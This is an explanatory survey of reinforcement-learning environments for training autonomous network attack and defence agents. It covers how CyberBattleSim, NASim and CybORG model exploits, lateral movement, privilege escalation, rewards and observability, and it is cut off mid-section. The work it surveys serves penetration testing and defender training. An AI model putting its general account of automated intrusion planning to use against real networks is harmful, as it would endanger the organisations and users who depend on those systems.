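# Reinforcement-learning gyms for autonomous cyber operations and what they show about attack agents

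## What is a cyber operations gym, and why train attack agents in one?

A cyber operations gym is a software environment in which a program learns by trial and error to attack or defend a computer network. The program, called an agent, chooses an action, such as scanning a machine. The environment computes the result and returns an observation and a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns to choose actions that lead to higher rewards. The name comes from OpenAI Gym, a toolkit with a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments, which researchers had already used for video games, robot simulators and control systems.

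The people who built the first gyms wanted attack agents mainly for defensive reasons. Organisations already pay specialists to break into their networks with permission, known as penetration testing, so that they can repair the weaknesses found. Schwartz (2019), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, started from the shortage of such specialists and the time a good test takes. Li, Fayad and Taylor (2021), in *CyGIL*, made a similar case about red-team exercises, in which experts imitate a real adversary, often for weeks or months. They also hoped that a learning agent would find attack sequences the experts had not anticipated. Attack agents are also useful for training defensive agents. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 practitioners, warns that a defender trained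 against one predictable attacker tends to be brittle, and recommends training attacker and defender against each other where feasible.

### The course of an intrusion

An intruder first needs a foothold, meaning control of one machine or access point. From there, as Schwartz describes it, the intruder gathers information to find a vulnerability, exploits it to gain control of a machine, and repeats both steps from the new position until the target is within reach. Moving from one compromised machine to others is called lateral movement, and gaining higher access rights on a machine already entered is called privilege escalation. The intruder may also collect passwords and other credentials, and may finish by gathering files and sending them out of the network. ATT&CK, a catalogue of reported attacker behaviour that the non-profit MITRE maintains, groups techniques into stages like these,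 and several gyms use its labels.

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), which announced the CyberBattleSim gym, gives a small example. The attacker starts on one infected workstation, reaches a second through a flaw in file sharing, and signs in to a third with a stored credential. It then takes over a web server and uses leaked connection details to get into a database. CyberBattleSim assumes the first infection, and CyGIL likewise leaves out the phishing email or malicious link that would normally cause it, so neither gym tests whether an agent could get in from outside.

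Security exercises name participants by colour. Red agents attack, blue agents defend, and green agents simulate ordinary users and their network traffic. Usually only one of these agents learns. The others, if the gym includes them, often follow fixed rules and are part of the learner's environment.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this cycle of action, observation and reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed, and in current work that rule is usually a neural network. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting position to a stopping point such as capturing the target or running out of steps. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected discounted return, which from time step t is

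Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a reward twenty steps further off counts for about 36 per cent of its face value.

The designer of the gym decides what earns reward. In the simplest CyGIL exercise, each action subtracted one point, except the one that successfully extracted the target file, which earned 99. The shortest successful attack took four actions, so its undiscounted total was 96. An agent that scored 96 had found the shortest route, but the reward didn't penalize noisy actions.

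The underlying formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Hicks and colleagues write as the tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R is the set of possible rewards, and γ is the discount factor. The model makes one strong assumption, called the Markov property, which is that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

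Unlike an MDP agent, an attacker does not see the whole state, because the state includes the software and settings of machines the attacker has never touched. In CyGIL, the red agent starts with no information about the network and learns about it from the output of its own commands. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases with the tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). It adds to the MDP the set of possible observations, Ω, and the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

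Since the agent cannot know the state, it can instead hold a belief b, a probability for every state it might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state, the factor O gives more weight to states that explain the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) applies the rule to a single machine with eight equally likely configurations. A scan that finds a certain port open rules out two of them and raises the probability of each of the other six from 1/8 to 1/6. A failed exploit rules out only the configuration in which it would have worked, leaving the other seven at 1/7 each.

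So a failed attack also gives the attacker information, which can change what is worth trying next. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2013), a second paper by the same researchers, considers two exploits that both fail if a certain memory protection is switched on. Capturing the machine earns 100 points and each action subtracts 10. Before any exploit has failed, the second exploit has about a 20 per cent chance of working, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If the first exploit fails, the protection is probably on, the second exploit's chance drops to about 5 per cent, and its expected value drops to −5. The best policy is then to stop attacking that machine, whereas a planner with a fixed list of exploits would still try the second one.

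Learning agents seldom compute beliefs explicitly. Some keep a memory of earlier observations instead. Schwartz defined the state as the attacker's own knowledge, recording whether each service on each machine was present, absent or unknown. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, but it assumes that the attacker already has a map of the network. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of machines and services. With 16 machines and five services, the service entries alone allow 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸.

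### What runs in a simulator, an emulator and a cyber range

A simulator is a program that represents the network as data and applies rules to that data, with no real machines involved. CyberBattleSim, for example, models a vulnerability as a condition on the machine, a probability of success and an outcome such as a leaked credential, and it never runs exploit code. It can run on a laptop. It is also comparatively safe because, as Microsoft points out, an agent trained on such abstractions cannot directly attack a real system. The same abstraction is the approach's chief scientific weakness, because it means an agent's score is not evidence about real systems.

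An emulator runs real operating systems and services in virtual machines or containers, and the agent's actions run real tools. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) describes a gym with both a simulator and an emulator, so each action has two definitions. In the simulator, an action is a set of preconditions and a change to the stored state, while in the emulator it is a command that runs on a virtual machine and may fail for reasons nobody thought to model. Emulation needs more hardware and takes much more time, and because the exploits are real, the network needs to be isolated from anything that matters.

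Cyber ranges are emulated networks too, but people build them for exercises and tests, usually at a larger scale and with more features of a real organisation. Standen and colleagues reviewed several emulated testbeds that predate the gyms. Some used cloud infrastructure to reproduce enterprise-like networks with simulated users. DETERlab, which runs on its own local hardware, takes a significant amount of time to reset or reconfigure. This delay seriously hampers training, although it is tolerable when testing a finished agent a few times.

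### Why simulation became the default

An agent learning by trial and error wastes many actions because it starts with no idea which ones help. It picks more or less at random and has to stumble on a success before it can learn anything. On one small CyberBattleSim network, the best attack takes about 20 actions, and a person needs about 50 on a first try. A random agent used about 500 steps, many of which failed because firewalls blocked them or the credentials were wrong.

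Even a success teaches only a little. Schwartz used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. With the step size α at 0.1, as in the table-based versions of these experiments, each experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the newly calculated value. In this basic form, each update also carries a reward's effect back by only one action, so the agent must repeat a long attack many times before it learns the value of the opening moves.

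How much this matters depends on how long each repetition takes. Schwartz's simulator processed between about 17,000 and 126,000 actions per second on a single laptop core. Between two virtual machines, the same laptop ran about four scans per second, or one exploit every three to five seconds. On three simulated networks of 16 machines, the agents settled on near-optimal attacks after about 100 to somewhat over 1,000 episodes, and none needed much more than a minute. In the harder of two CyGIL exercises, by contrast, a single action took up to two minutes and an episode took 20 to 30 minutes. A thousand episodes at that pace would take two to three weeks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and CyGIL episodes grew shorter as the agent improved. Li and colleagues actually trained their agents in hours to days.

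Training in an emulator is possible, but one training run is rarely enough. Results in reinforcement learning vary with the random seed, so a sound experiment repeats the training several times, and an agent meant to cope with varied networks needs to practise on varied networks. Each repeat and each new network adds to the time and hardware that emulation needs. A live network is not an alternative, because the agent learns by making mistakes and real users depend on the machines. Hicks and colleagues therefore describe the simulator as the standard way to train, but warn that an agent may learn quirks of the simulation that do not exist elsewhere. The differences between a simulator and real systems that make a policy do worse on the real ones are usually called the sim-to-real gap.

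### Where the gyms came from

Before the gyms existed, Sarraute and colleagues, one of them at the penetration-testing company Core Security, modelled an attack as a POMDP, which they first presented at a workshop in 2011. Earlier planners had assumed complete knowledge of the network or had scanned everything in advance. The POMDP allowed a planner to scan only where it was worthwhile, but the solver ran out of memory with eight machines. Their follow-up work split the network into single-machine problems and handled about 100 machines and 100 exploits in under 37 seconds. On networks small enough to check, this reduced attack quality by about 2 per cent on average. Both versions still needed someone to supply the probabilities. Schwartz turned to reinforcement learning because it doesn't need a model with those probabilities, only states, actions and rewards. The simulator from that project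 became NASim, the Network Attack Simulator.

Several defence laboratories and one large company followed within about two years. In *CybORG* (2020), Baillie, Standen and colleagues announced a gym that would combine simulation with emulation, and the Australian defence researchers behind it reported their first transfer tests in 2021. Microsoft began work on *CyberBattleSim* in February 2020 and released the code in April 2021. FARLAND, which *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes as a collaboration between MITRE and the US National Security Agency, trains defenders through tasks of increasing difficulty. CyGIL, from Canada's defence research agency, used emulation from the start. Much of the later work has focused on defence. A version of CybORG became a standard benchmark for defenders through a series of public challenges, and newer environments such as Cyberwheel and PrimAITE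 also support defensive research. However, Hicks and colleagues now suggest language models as a source of more varied attackers.

### Four claims a result might support

The weakest claim is that an agent does well in the network it trained on. Schwartz's experiments support this claim, which is somewhat useful because it means a learning algorithm can discover an attack path that nobody showed it. But Microsoft notes that a person who replays a fixed network soon remembers the winning sequence, and an agent can do the same without learning anything about networks in general.

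A stronger claim is that the agent generalises, meaning that it does well in simulated networks it has never seen. Such a result is more convincing when the new networks differ more from those used in training. Microsoft trained an agent on a network of size 4 and found that it performed very well on one of size 10, but the two networks had a common structure.

A still stronger claim is that the agent works on real machines, where its choices have to succeed through real tools against real operating systems. When a policy trained in a simulator does this without further training, it is called zero-shot transfer. But success on real machines does not show that an agent can generalise. In its harder exercise, the CyGIL agent learned to reach the central login server of a nine-host network of virtual machines, but this was the same network it had practised on.

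The strongest claim is that the agent has operational capability, meaning it can reach its objective against a real, defended organisation under real constraints. Success then depends as much on the defenders as on the machines. Sarraute and colleagues conceded that once an administrator reacts to the attack, the problem is no longer the kind of POMDP they model but a game between adversaries. A real network also can't be reset between attempts as a gym can, so an attacker who sets off an alarm on the first attempt may face a changed network on the second.

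## How does a gym turn a network attack into a game?

To turn a network attack into a game that a program can practise, a gym's designer decides what the environment tracks, how much of that the attacker sees, which actions exist, when an action succeeds, what reward it earns and when the episode ends. Each of these decisions can make the game easier or harder in ways that are not visible in the final score. CyberBattleSim, NASim and CybORG made these decisions differently, and many later gyms copy or extend one of the three.

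All three have the same two basic controls, which they took from OpenAI Gym. `reset` returns the network to its starting position, and `step` carries out a single action. According to NASim's *Environment* page, a step returns the new observation, the reward, and two yes-or-no values for whether the agent has reached the goal and whether it has run out of steps.

### CyberBattleSim

CyberBattleSim stores a network as a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. Each node has an operating system, services, firewall rules, a value and a list of vulnerabilities planted by the designer. The state also records which nodes the attacker owns. Most nodes stand for machines, but some in the toy capture-the-flag network supplied with the code are files or programs. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) reconstructs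 a nine-stop attack path through this network from the supplied solution. The path starts at an ordinary client machine, passes through a website, a code repository and cloud storage, and ends at a virtual machine in the cloud. The website and a cloud management service each appear twice, the second time under an account named "monitor", because gaining higher rights on a machine in this network means taking over another node.

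Each vulnerability has a precondition, written as a Boolean formula that combines a machine's named properties with "and", "or" and "not". A designer could write, for example, that a flaw exists on any machine that runs Windows and shares files and lacks a certain patch. If the formula is false for the target machine, the attack fails. If it is true, the attack succeeds at random with a preset probability, and a success always has the outcome that the designer chose in advance. Microsoft lists the possible outcomes as a leaked credential, a reference to another node, a hidden property of the node, ownership of it, or higher rights on it. In one of its examples, a code repository has credentials in its history, and the attacker gets them by selecting the right attack, without having to search.

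*CyGym* (2025), a later gym with much the same scheme, puts the rule into symbols. An exploit e has a set Xₑ of machine states in which it can work, a success probability pₑ and an effect Δxₑ. If the machine's state x lies outside Xₑ, the exploit fails. If x lies inside it, then with probability pₑ the new state is

x′ = x ∨ Δxₑ.

The sign ∨ is a logical "or", applied to the yes-or-no entries of the state. It can only turn a no into a yes, so a successful exploit in the game can only add to what the attacker has gained, though a real exploit can also crash the service it targets. CyGym also gives each exploit a running time, so a slow attack takes several steps to have its effect.

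The CyberBattleSim attacker has three kinds of action. A local attack exploits a flaw on a machine the attacker already owns, for instance to look for passwords in its command history. A remote attack exploits a flaw on another machine the attacker can see. The third action, connect, uses a credential found earlier to sign in to another machine, which is how the attacker takes over nodes in the toy network. Walter and colleagues give three conditions for connect to succeed: the attacker has already discovered the target, the port matches a service running there, and the credential fits.

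In *DefenderBench* (2025), which turns the gym into a text game for language models, the agent must specify a source, a target, a port and a credential for each connect action. With ten nodes and, say, five ports and five credentials, there are 10 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 possible connect actions, nearly all of them useless at any given moment. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) report in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* that an invalid action would crash the original environment, which kept many standard learning algorithms from working with it directly. They added a layer of software that catches invalid actions and can penalize the agent for them.

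After each step, the attacker receives an observation in two parts. According to Kunz and colleagues, one part covers what has just happened, such as newly discovered nodes or a successful lateral move. The other sums up the episode so far, including every credential the attacker has found, so the attacker does not have to keep its own record. NASim does not provide this summary by default.

Rewards depend mainly on the value of the node. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of 100 points for a domain controller, the server that manages a network's logins, and 10 for a workstation. Researchers change these numbers to suit their purposes. Walter and colleagues wrote a new scale for the toy network because it had no negative rewards and they wanted to penalise contact with decoys. An attacker earned 1,000 points for control of a node, 50 for an exploit that worked and 5,000 for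 winning. It lost 1 for each use of an exploit, 10 for a wrong password and 100 for touching a decoy. On the ordinary scale, Kunz and colleagues cite total scores of about 270 for a Q-learning agent and up to 430 for one with a neural network, in episodes of 1,500 steps. These totals can't be compared with scores on the new scale, even though both games use the same underlying network.

An episode ends after a set number of steps, or earlier if the attacker meets a goal such as owning a certain share of the nodes. Attackers can therefore be compared by how many actions they take instead of by their total reward. The earlier figures for the toy network, about 20 actions at best, 50 for a person and 500 for a random agent, are such counts. Walter and colleagues let a random agent pick among the valid actions and noted that it did surprisingly well, because few actions are valid at any one time,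 so a trained agent's score in this gym means little unless it is compared with a random agent's.

### NASim

NASim represents a network as a table with one row per machine. According to NASim's *HostVector* page, a row holds the machine's address, value, operating system, services and processes. It also records whether the attacker has discovered the machine, can reach it or has compromised it, and the attacker's level of access. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* that only those last four entries can change during an episode. Machines therefore never install patches, change their software or shut down.

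The smallest ready-made scenario, "tiny", shows how little a designer has to write. NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios* page defines three Linux machines, each in its own subnet (a section of the network). All three run the same remote-login service and the same web-server process. The attacker has one exploit, which works against the login service with probability 0.8 and gives ordinary user access, and one privilege escalation, which always works against the web-server process and gives root access, meaning full control. Two of the machines are targets, each worth 100 points to an attacker who gains root access on it. A firewall rule blocks login connections from the public machine to the first target, but the public machine can connect to the second, so the attacker has to take the second target before it can reach the first.

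NASim has six types of action, apart from doing nothing. A subnet scan looks for other machines from one that the attacker already holds. Service, process and operating-system scans each reveal one kind of information about a single machine. An exploit attacks a service from outside, and a privilege escalation attacks a process on a machine that the attacker has entered. Since each action applies to one machine, the length of the full list is

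|A| = H × (4 + O × (S + P)),

where H is the number of machines, 4 is the number of scans, and O, S and P are the numbers of operating systems, services and processes. Simon and colleagues used up to eight machines and two each of the others, which gives 8 × (4 + 2 × 4) = 96 actions.

According to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* page, a fixed list of this sort gives the attacker the address of every machine on the network, including those it has not found. A real intruder would have to discover the addresses and would not know at first how many there were. The designers accepted this difference because common neural networks need a fixed number of outputs.

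In other respects, NASim's attacker sees less than CyberBattleSim's. Simon and colleagues describe observations that contain only the result of the latest action. If the agent scans one machine and then another, the second observation doesn't include the first result. A zero in the table can mean either that a machine does not run a service or that the agent has never checked. Simon and colleagues defend this as realistic, since scanning tools report what they find and the tester has to keep notes. NASim also has a mode in which the agent sees the full state, which they say most research on automated penetration testing has assumed. An agent trained that way never has to learn when a scan is worthwhile.

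The gym first checks whether an exploit can work. The attacker must be able to reach the target, the firewall must let the relevant service through, and the target must run the service and operating system that the exploit is meant for. The attacker also needs sufficient access on the machine it attacks from, which by default means user access, according to NASim's *Actions* page. If any condition is not met, the exploit fails. Otherwise, it succeeds with a set probability. Each observation includes four flags, which NASim's *Observation* page lists as success, connection error, permission error and undefined error. The undefined error flag covers attempts that fail by chance, so the agent can tell them from blocked ones.

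Every action has a cost. In the version that Simon and colleagues use, the reward at step t is

- −cost(aₜ) + V_d × n for a subnet scan that finds n new machines,
- −cost(aₜ) + V_h for a successful privilege escalation,
- −cost(aₜ) for anything else.

V_d is the value of discovering a machine, and V_h is the value of controlling it. A scan carries a penalty of 1. An exploit or privilege escalation carries a penalty of 3 because it takes more effort and is more likely to be detected. A target is worth 100, and any other machine is worth 5.

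The episode ends when the attacker has compromised all the target machines or used up its steps. "Tiny" allows 1,000 steps. Simon and colleagues raised the limit to 5,000 for their larger networks, because a short limit can make the problem artificially easy by discarding episodes in which an agent gets lost. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026), whose simulator borrows from both NASim and CybORG, instead ends the game when the attacker's budget runs out.

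Ending the game at the last target also gives the attacker information it would not have in reality. An intruder in an unfamiliar network does not know how many sensitive machines there are, so it can't know that it has found them all. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) therefore removed the automatic ending in *NASimEmu*, a modified NASim with an emulator attached, and gave the agent an action for stopping. They left other researchers to work out how an agent should learn to use that action, and cut off their own experiments at 20 steps.

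### One attack, action by action

A short attack on two machines shows how these rules fit together. Suppose every action subtracts 1 point and the only reward is 100 points for root access on an internal machine. The attacker starts on its own computer outside the network, as in the NASim successor that *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) describes.

| Step | Action | Result | Reward |
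|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subnet scan from the attacker's own computer | A public server appears | −1 |
| 2 | Service scan of the server | The server runs a service the attacker can exploit | −1 |
| 3 | Exploit against that service | The random draw goes against the attacker | −1 |
| 4 | The same exploit again | The attacker has user access on the server | −1 |
| 5 | Subnet scan from the server | An internal machine appears | −1 |
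| 6 | Service scan of the internal machine | It runs an exploitable service too | −1 |
| 7 | Exploit against that service | The attacker has user access on the internal machine | −1 |
| 8 | Privilege escalation | The attacker has root access and wins the prize | +99 |

Without discounting, the return is 100 − 8 = 92. With a discount factor of 0.95, the costs add up to slightly less, but the prize shrinks a good deal because it arrives seven steps after the first reward:

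G = −(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁷) + 100 × 0.95⁷ ≈ −6.73 + 69.83 ≈ 63.1.

If the exploit had worked at step 3, the attack would have taken seven actions and returned 93 undiscounted, or about 67.5 discounted. The failure therefore lowers the undiscounted return by one point and the discounted return by more than four. Most of the discounted loss comes from receiving the prize later, so discounting encourages an agent to finish quickly even when the penalty for each action is small.

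The agent receives only negative rewards for the first seven steps. Until it has reached step 8 at least once, it can't learn from its rewards that step 5 is better than scanning the server again. A bonus for each newly discovered machine, which the reward rule above allows, would add some reward at steps 1 and 5.

Small changes in the rules also change the best attack. By default, NASim requires only user access for a subnet scan, but Simon, Libin and Mees require root access. Under their rule, the attacker would have to escalate its privileges on the server before step 5. If the escalation worked on the first try and earned no reward, the return would fall to 91, or about 58.9 with discounting. A policy trained under the default rule would try to scan at step 5 and get a permission error.

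### CybORG

CybORG describes each machine in much more detail than NASim. Its simulator is a finite-state machine, a model that is always in one of a limited number of configurations and moves between them by fixed rules. For each host, the scenario defines the operating system's version and patches, the running processes and their owners, and the user accounts with their passwords. The state also includes file creation and the opening and closing of network connections. Standen and colleagues wanted this detail so that fewer actions would work in the simulator but fail on a real system.

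Standen and colleagues describe preconditions and effects for each CybORG action, but no separate success probability like the one NASim attaches to each exploit. After each action, the attacker receives a dictionary of labelled entries. One entry records whether the action succeeded, and can be "unknown". The others cover the hosts that the attacker could plausibly observe with its tools, sorted into network interfaces, sessions, users, system information and processes. NASim's four flags always classify a failure, whereas CybORG allows for the common case where a tool returns nothing useful.

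CybORG doesn't have a fixed set of moves, because each scenario defines its own agents, actions, starting information and rewards. The first published scenario put the attacker's machine in one subnet and two other hosts, a gateway and an internal Windows server, in another. The attacker had eight actions:

- two kinds of scan, and a command to read a machine's network settings
- password guessing against a remote-login service, and one known exploit against Windows file sharing
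- upgrading a basic session to a more capable one, and routing further attacks through a captured machine
- waiting.

Most of these need parameters, such as a target, and the agent had to learn the right values. A filter kept it from choosing values it had not yet encountered, so unlike NASim's attacker, it could not target a machine before discovering it. Another piece of software turned the dictionary into a fixed-length list of numbers, because a neural network can't take a dictionary as input. The information the agent learns from therefore depends partly on the choices of whoever wrote that conversion.

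The agent earned a large reward for full control of the Windows server, moderate rewards for ordinary access to either host, and small rewards for new information about the network. Actions carried no penalty. An episode ended when the agent controlled the server or after 20 steps, and the shortest possible attack took seven steps. In the traced NASim episode, the only positive reward comes at the end, while this scheme also rewards intermediate steps. That makes learning faster, but the designer chose those steps in advance, so success is weaker evidence that the agent discovered an attack by itself.

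Later CybORG scenarios shifted the focus from the attacker to the defender. In the second of the public CAGE challenges, competitors submitted defenders, and the attackers followed fixed rules (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, 2025). *CAGE Challenge 4* is set at a military base that controls drones, and it assigns a separate defending agent to each security zone of the network. Its mission has three phases, and the phase determines which parts of the network can communicate (*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, 2025). A score "in CybORG" could refer to any of these games, and in most of them the attacker does not learn.

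### What the models leave out

None of the three simulators executes attack code. NASim defines an exploit by its name, target service, operating system, probability of success, cost and the level of access it gives. The agent can learn when to choose an exploit, but it can't learn to write one, adapt one to a different software version or get one past a security product. This omission is reasonable for research on planning, but it means that "the agent exploited the server" describes a much smaller achievement in a gym than in a report on a real intrusion.

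The simulators leave out network traffic as well. Microsoft called this a significant limitation but considered traffic unnecessary for studying how a network's layout and configuration affect lateral movement. Without traffic, a simulated defender has no packets to inspect, so CyberBattleSim's built-in defender detects attacks with a preset probability. NASim can represent the noise an attacker makes only as part of an action's cost.

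NASim has no credentials, so it can't represent an attack like the one on CyberBattleSim's toy network, which consists largely of finding passwords and signing in with them. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) added a simple form of credentials to NASim. A new wiretapping action returns login details, which the program stores as numbers from 1 to 9. Every machine in a subnet yields the same details, so the attacker doesn't have to choose which one to wiretap. NASimEmu also lacks credentials, although Janisch and colleagues expect that someone could add them in the way CyberBattleSim does.

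The gyms' firewalls are simpler than real ones. An administrator normally writes rules for numbered ports, and the same service can use different ports on different machines. NASim's rules name services instead, so the agent never has to choose a port. NASimEmu simplifies further by either allowing or blocking all traffic between two subnets. C-CyberBattleSim, a newer descendant of Microsoft's gym, restores some of the detail. Its *Scenario Generation* page describes rules that control access by port in each direction.

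The way gyms handle failed exploits probably distorts an agent's behaviour most. Janisch and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator assumes an exploit will work if the corresponding service is running, although in reality someone may have patched the service or configured it differently. NASim gives exploits a success probability, but this doesn't represent patching, because the gym makes a fresh random draw at every attempt. An agent that tries the exploit in "tiny" up to five times will get in with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent, whereas every attempt against a patched server would fail for the same reason. An agent trained in NASim therefore learns to persist, while the planner of Sarraute and colleagues, described earlier, took one failure as a sign that the next exploit would probably fail too. CyberBattleSim can represent a patched server through a precondition, but only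 if the designer writes one.

NASim's scans also return unusually useful results. According to NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* page, designers typically leave out services the attacker has no exploit for, to keep the problem small. Almost every service a scan finds can therefore be exploited if the operating system matches. On a real network, most scan results are useless to the attacker, and much of the work is identifying the ones that matter.

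Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues say that NASimJax omits exploit timing, detection, the defenders' response, methods of staying in a network and data theft, among other things. They consider it suitable for research on finding attack paths, choosing actions under uncertainty and coping with varied layouts, but not for questions about exploit mechanics or active defenders. Results from NASim and CyberBattleSim seem best read the same way. The sequence of decisions an agent learns in simulation does carry over to some extent, since Janisch and colleagues got an agent trained in their simulator to work in their emulator, though they first had to adjust the simulator to fit what the emulator could do.

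### The main gyms compared

Several other gyms appear often in the literature. *NetSecGame*, from the Prague security research group Stratosphere IPS, is a simulator in which attackers and defenders connect to a central game server. According to its documentation, it ignores a scenario's firewall rules unless the user switches them on. Two results from the same scenario may therefore have been produced under different rules. *Cyberwheel*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, began as a simulator for research on defence and gained an emulator with version 2.0. Yawning Titan and PrimAITE, both from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, are used mainly to train defenders. Yawning Titan is the more abstract and treats a network as little more than a graph whose nodes vary in vulnerability.

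| Gym | What runs | Which side learns | Do networks vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBattleSim | Simulator | Red; also blue with the extension by Kunz and colleagues | Fixed layout, available in several sizes |
| NASim | Simulator | Red | Fixed within a scenario; a generator can make new scenarios |
| CybORG | Simulator and emulator | Red or blue, depending on the scenario | The scenario sets the layout; some values change at reset |
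| NetSecGame | Simulator | Red or blue | The user sets the layout; addresses can change |
| Cyberwheel | Simulator; also an emulator since version 2.0 | Red and blue, together since version 2.0 | The user sets the layout |
| CyGIL (2021) | Emulator | Red | Fixed within an exercise |
| Yawning Titan | Simulator | Blue | The user sets the layout; weaknesses and entry points can change at reset |
| PrimAITE | Simulator | Blue | The user sets the layout; it can change between episodes |

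Janisch and colleagues report that CybORG's developers never published its emulator and confirmed by email that they had stopped working on it. Most outside researchers who use CybORG have therefore had only the simulator.

Gyms can vary a network in several ways. New addresses stop an agent from memorising where a target is, but the attack path may stay the same. NASim can give the machines random operating systems and services, though according to its documentation the result may be a network in which the goal is unreachable. Simon, Libin and Mees's version, StochNASim, generates a new network of five to eight machines for every episode and ensures that a path to the targets exists. NASimJax goes further by changing which subnets connect to each other. It also checks every network it generates and adds vulnerable software where necessary, so that an agent never fails because the network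 was impossible to attack.

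## Can reinforcement learning produce an attacker that copes with unfamiliar networks?

Reinforcement learning can produce an attacker that copes with unfamiliar networks in a simulator, as long as those networks resemble the ones it trained on. Agents trained on many varied networks have kept their performance on new networks from the same generator, and some have coped with different layouts and sizes. But in all the experiments described here, the new networks contained only software and weaknesses that the agents already had actions for.

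### How the standard algorithms learn an attack

Q-learning, in the form described earlier, keeps its estimates in a table. The attacker usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks at random to keep exploring. Each entry is learned separately, so an agent that has learned to attack a web server at one address has learned nothing about an identical server at another. The table also becomes unmanageably large as machines are added.

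A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that calculates the estimate Q(s, a; θ), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The agent stores its past steps in a memory called a replay buffer. Training draws steps from the buffer at random and changes the weights to reduce the squared error

L(θ) = [r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]².

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights. Training refreshes this copy only occasionally, because otherwise the target would change with every update. All states share the same weights, so experience with one machine also changes the estimates for similar machines. This makes generalisation possible, but the neural network may just as easily learn to rely on an address or a position in a list.

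Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. One output of the neural network gives a probability for each action, and another, the critic, estimates V(s), the return to expect from the current state. After a batch of practice, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action was than the critic expected. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others by maximising the average of

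min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose that an exploit to which the policy gave a 10 per cent chance worked well, and that ε is 0.2. The formula offers no gain from raising that chance above 12 per cent in this round, so one lucky exploit can't overturn the whole policy. Most of the experiments below use PPO, partly because it trains more stably than earlier methods of its kind.

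### Long lists of actions

An attacker has to choose a target as well as a technique, so the number of possible actions grows with the network. In NASimJax, with two operating systems, three exploitable services and three exploitable processes, every machine adds 16 actions. Networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts therefore have 256, 416 and 640 actions. NetSecGame's count grows faster because each action also names the machine it starts from. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, calculate it as

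NM + 2N² + NS + N²D,

for N hosts, M networks, S services and D items of data. The terms cover network scans, the two kinds of search on a host, exploits and data theft. Their scenario has 11 hosts, four networks, 13 services and five items of data, which gives 1,034 actions. They assume that only 10 to 100 of these are valid at a typical moment.

Action masking sets the probability of invalid actions to almost zero before the agent chooses, so the agent doesn't waste training on machines it hasn't found yet. But a mask can reveal information the agent hasn't gathered. NASimJax's mask blocks every exploit that doesn't fit the target's operating system and services, even if the agent hasn't scanned for them. Since every exploit the agent can still choose will fit, the agent has little reason to scan a machine's software. A real attacker doesn't get this help, so NASimJax's success rates are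 probably too high.

Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues also tried splitting each decision in two, so that the agent first picks a machine and then picks an action for it. On a 40-host network, the agent chooses from at most 40 machines and then from 16 actions, instead of from 640 actions at once. They trained five agents of each type per network size and tested them on 50 networks of the same kind. The split made no real difference with 16 hosts. With 26 hosts, the two-stage agents gained the required access in 82 per cent of the networks, compared with 66 per cent for agents with masking alone. With 40 hosts, the two-stage agents succeeded in 42 per cent and the others in 14 per cent, even after a billion training steps. Long action lists therefore remain a serious obstacle, even on networks that an organisation would consider small.

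One of Ondřej and colleagues' DQN agents chooses from a list of actions that can change length from step to step. This works because the agent describes each currently valid action with 12 numbers, such as how many services the target runs and whether the attacker already controls it, and its neural network scores the actions one at a time.

### Rewards that arrive late

In the NetSecGame scenario, the attacker earns 100 points only when the target data reaches a server outside the organisation. Before that, it has to get into the server subnet, find the right machine and gain access to it, and it loses a point for every step.

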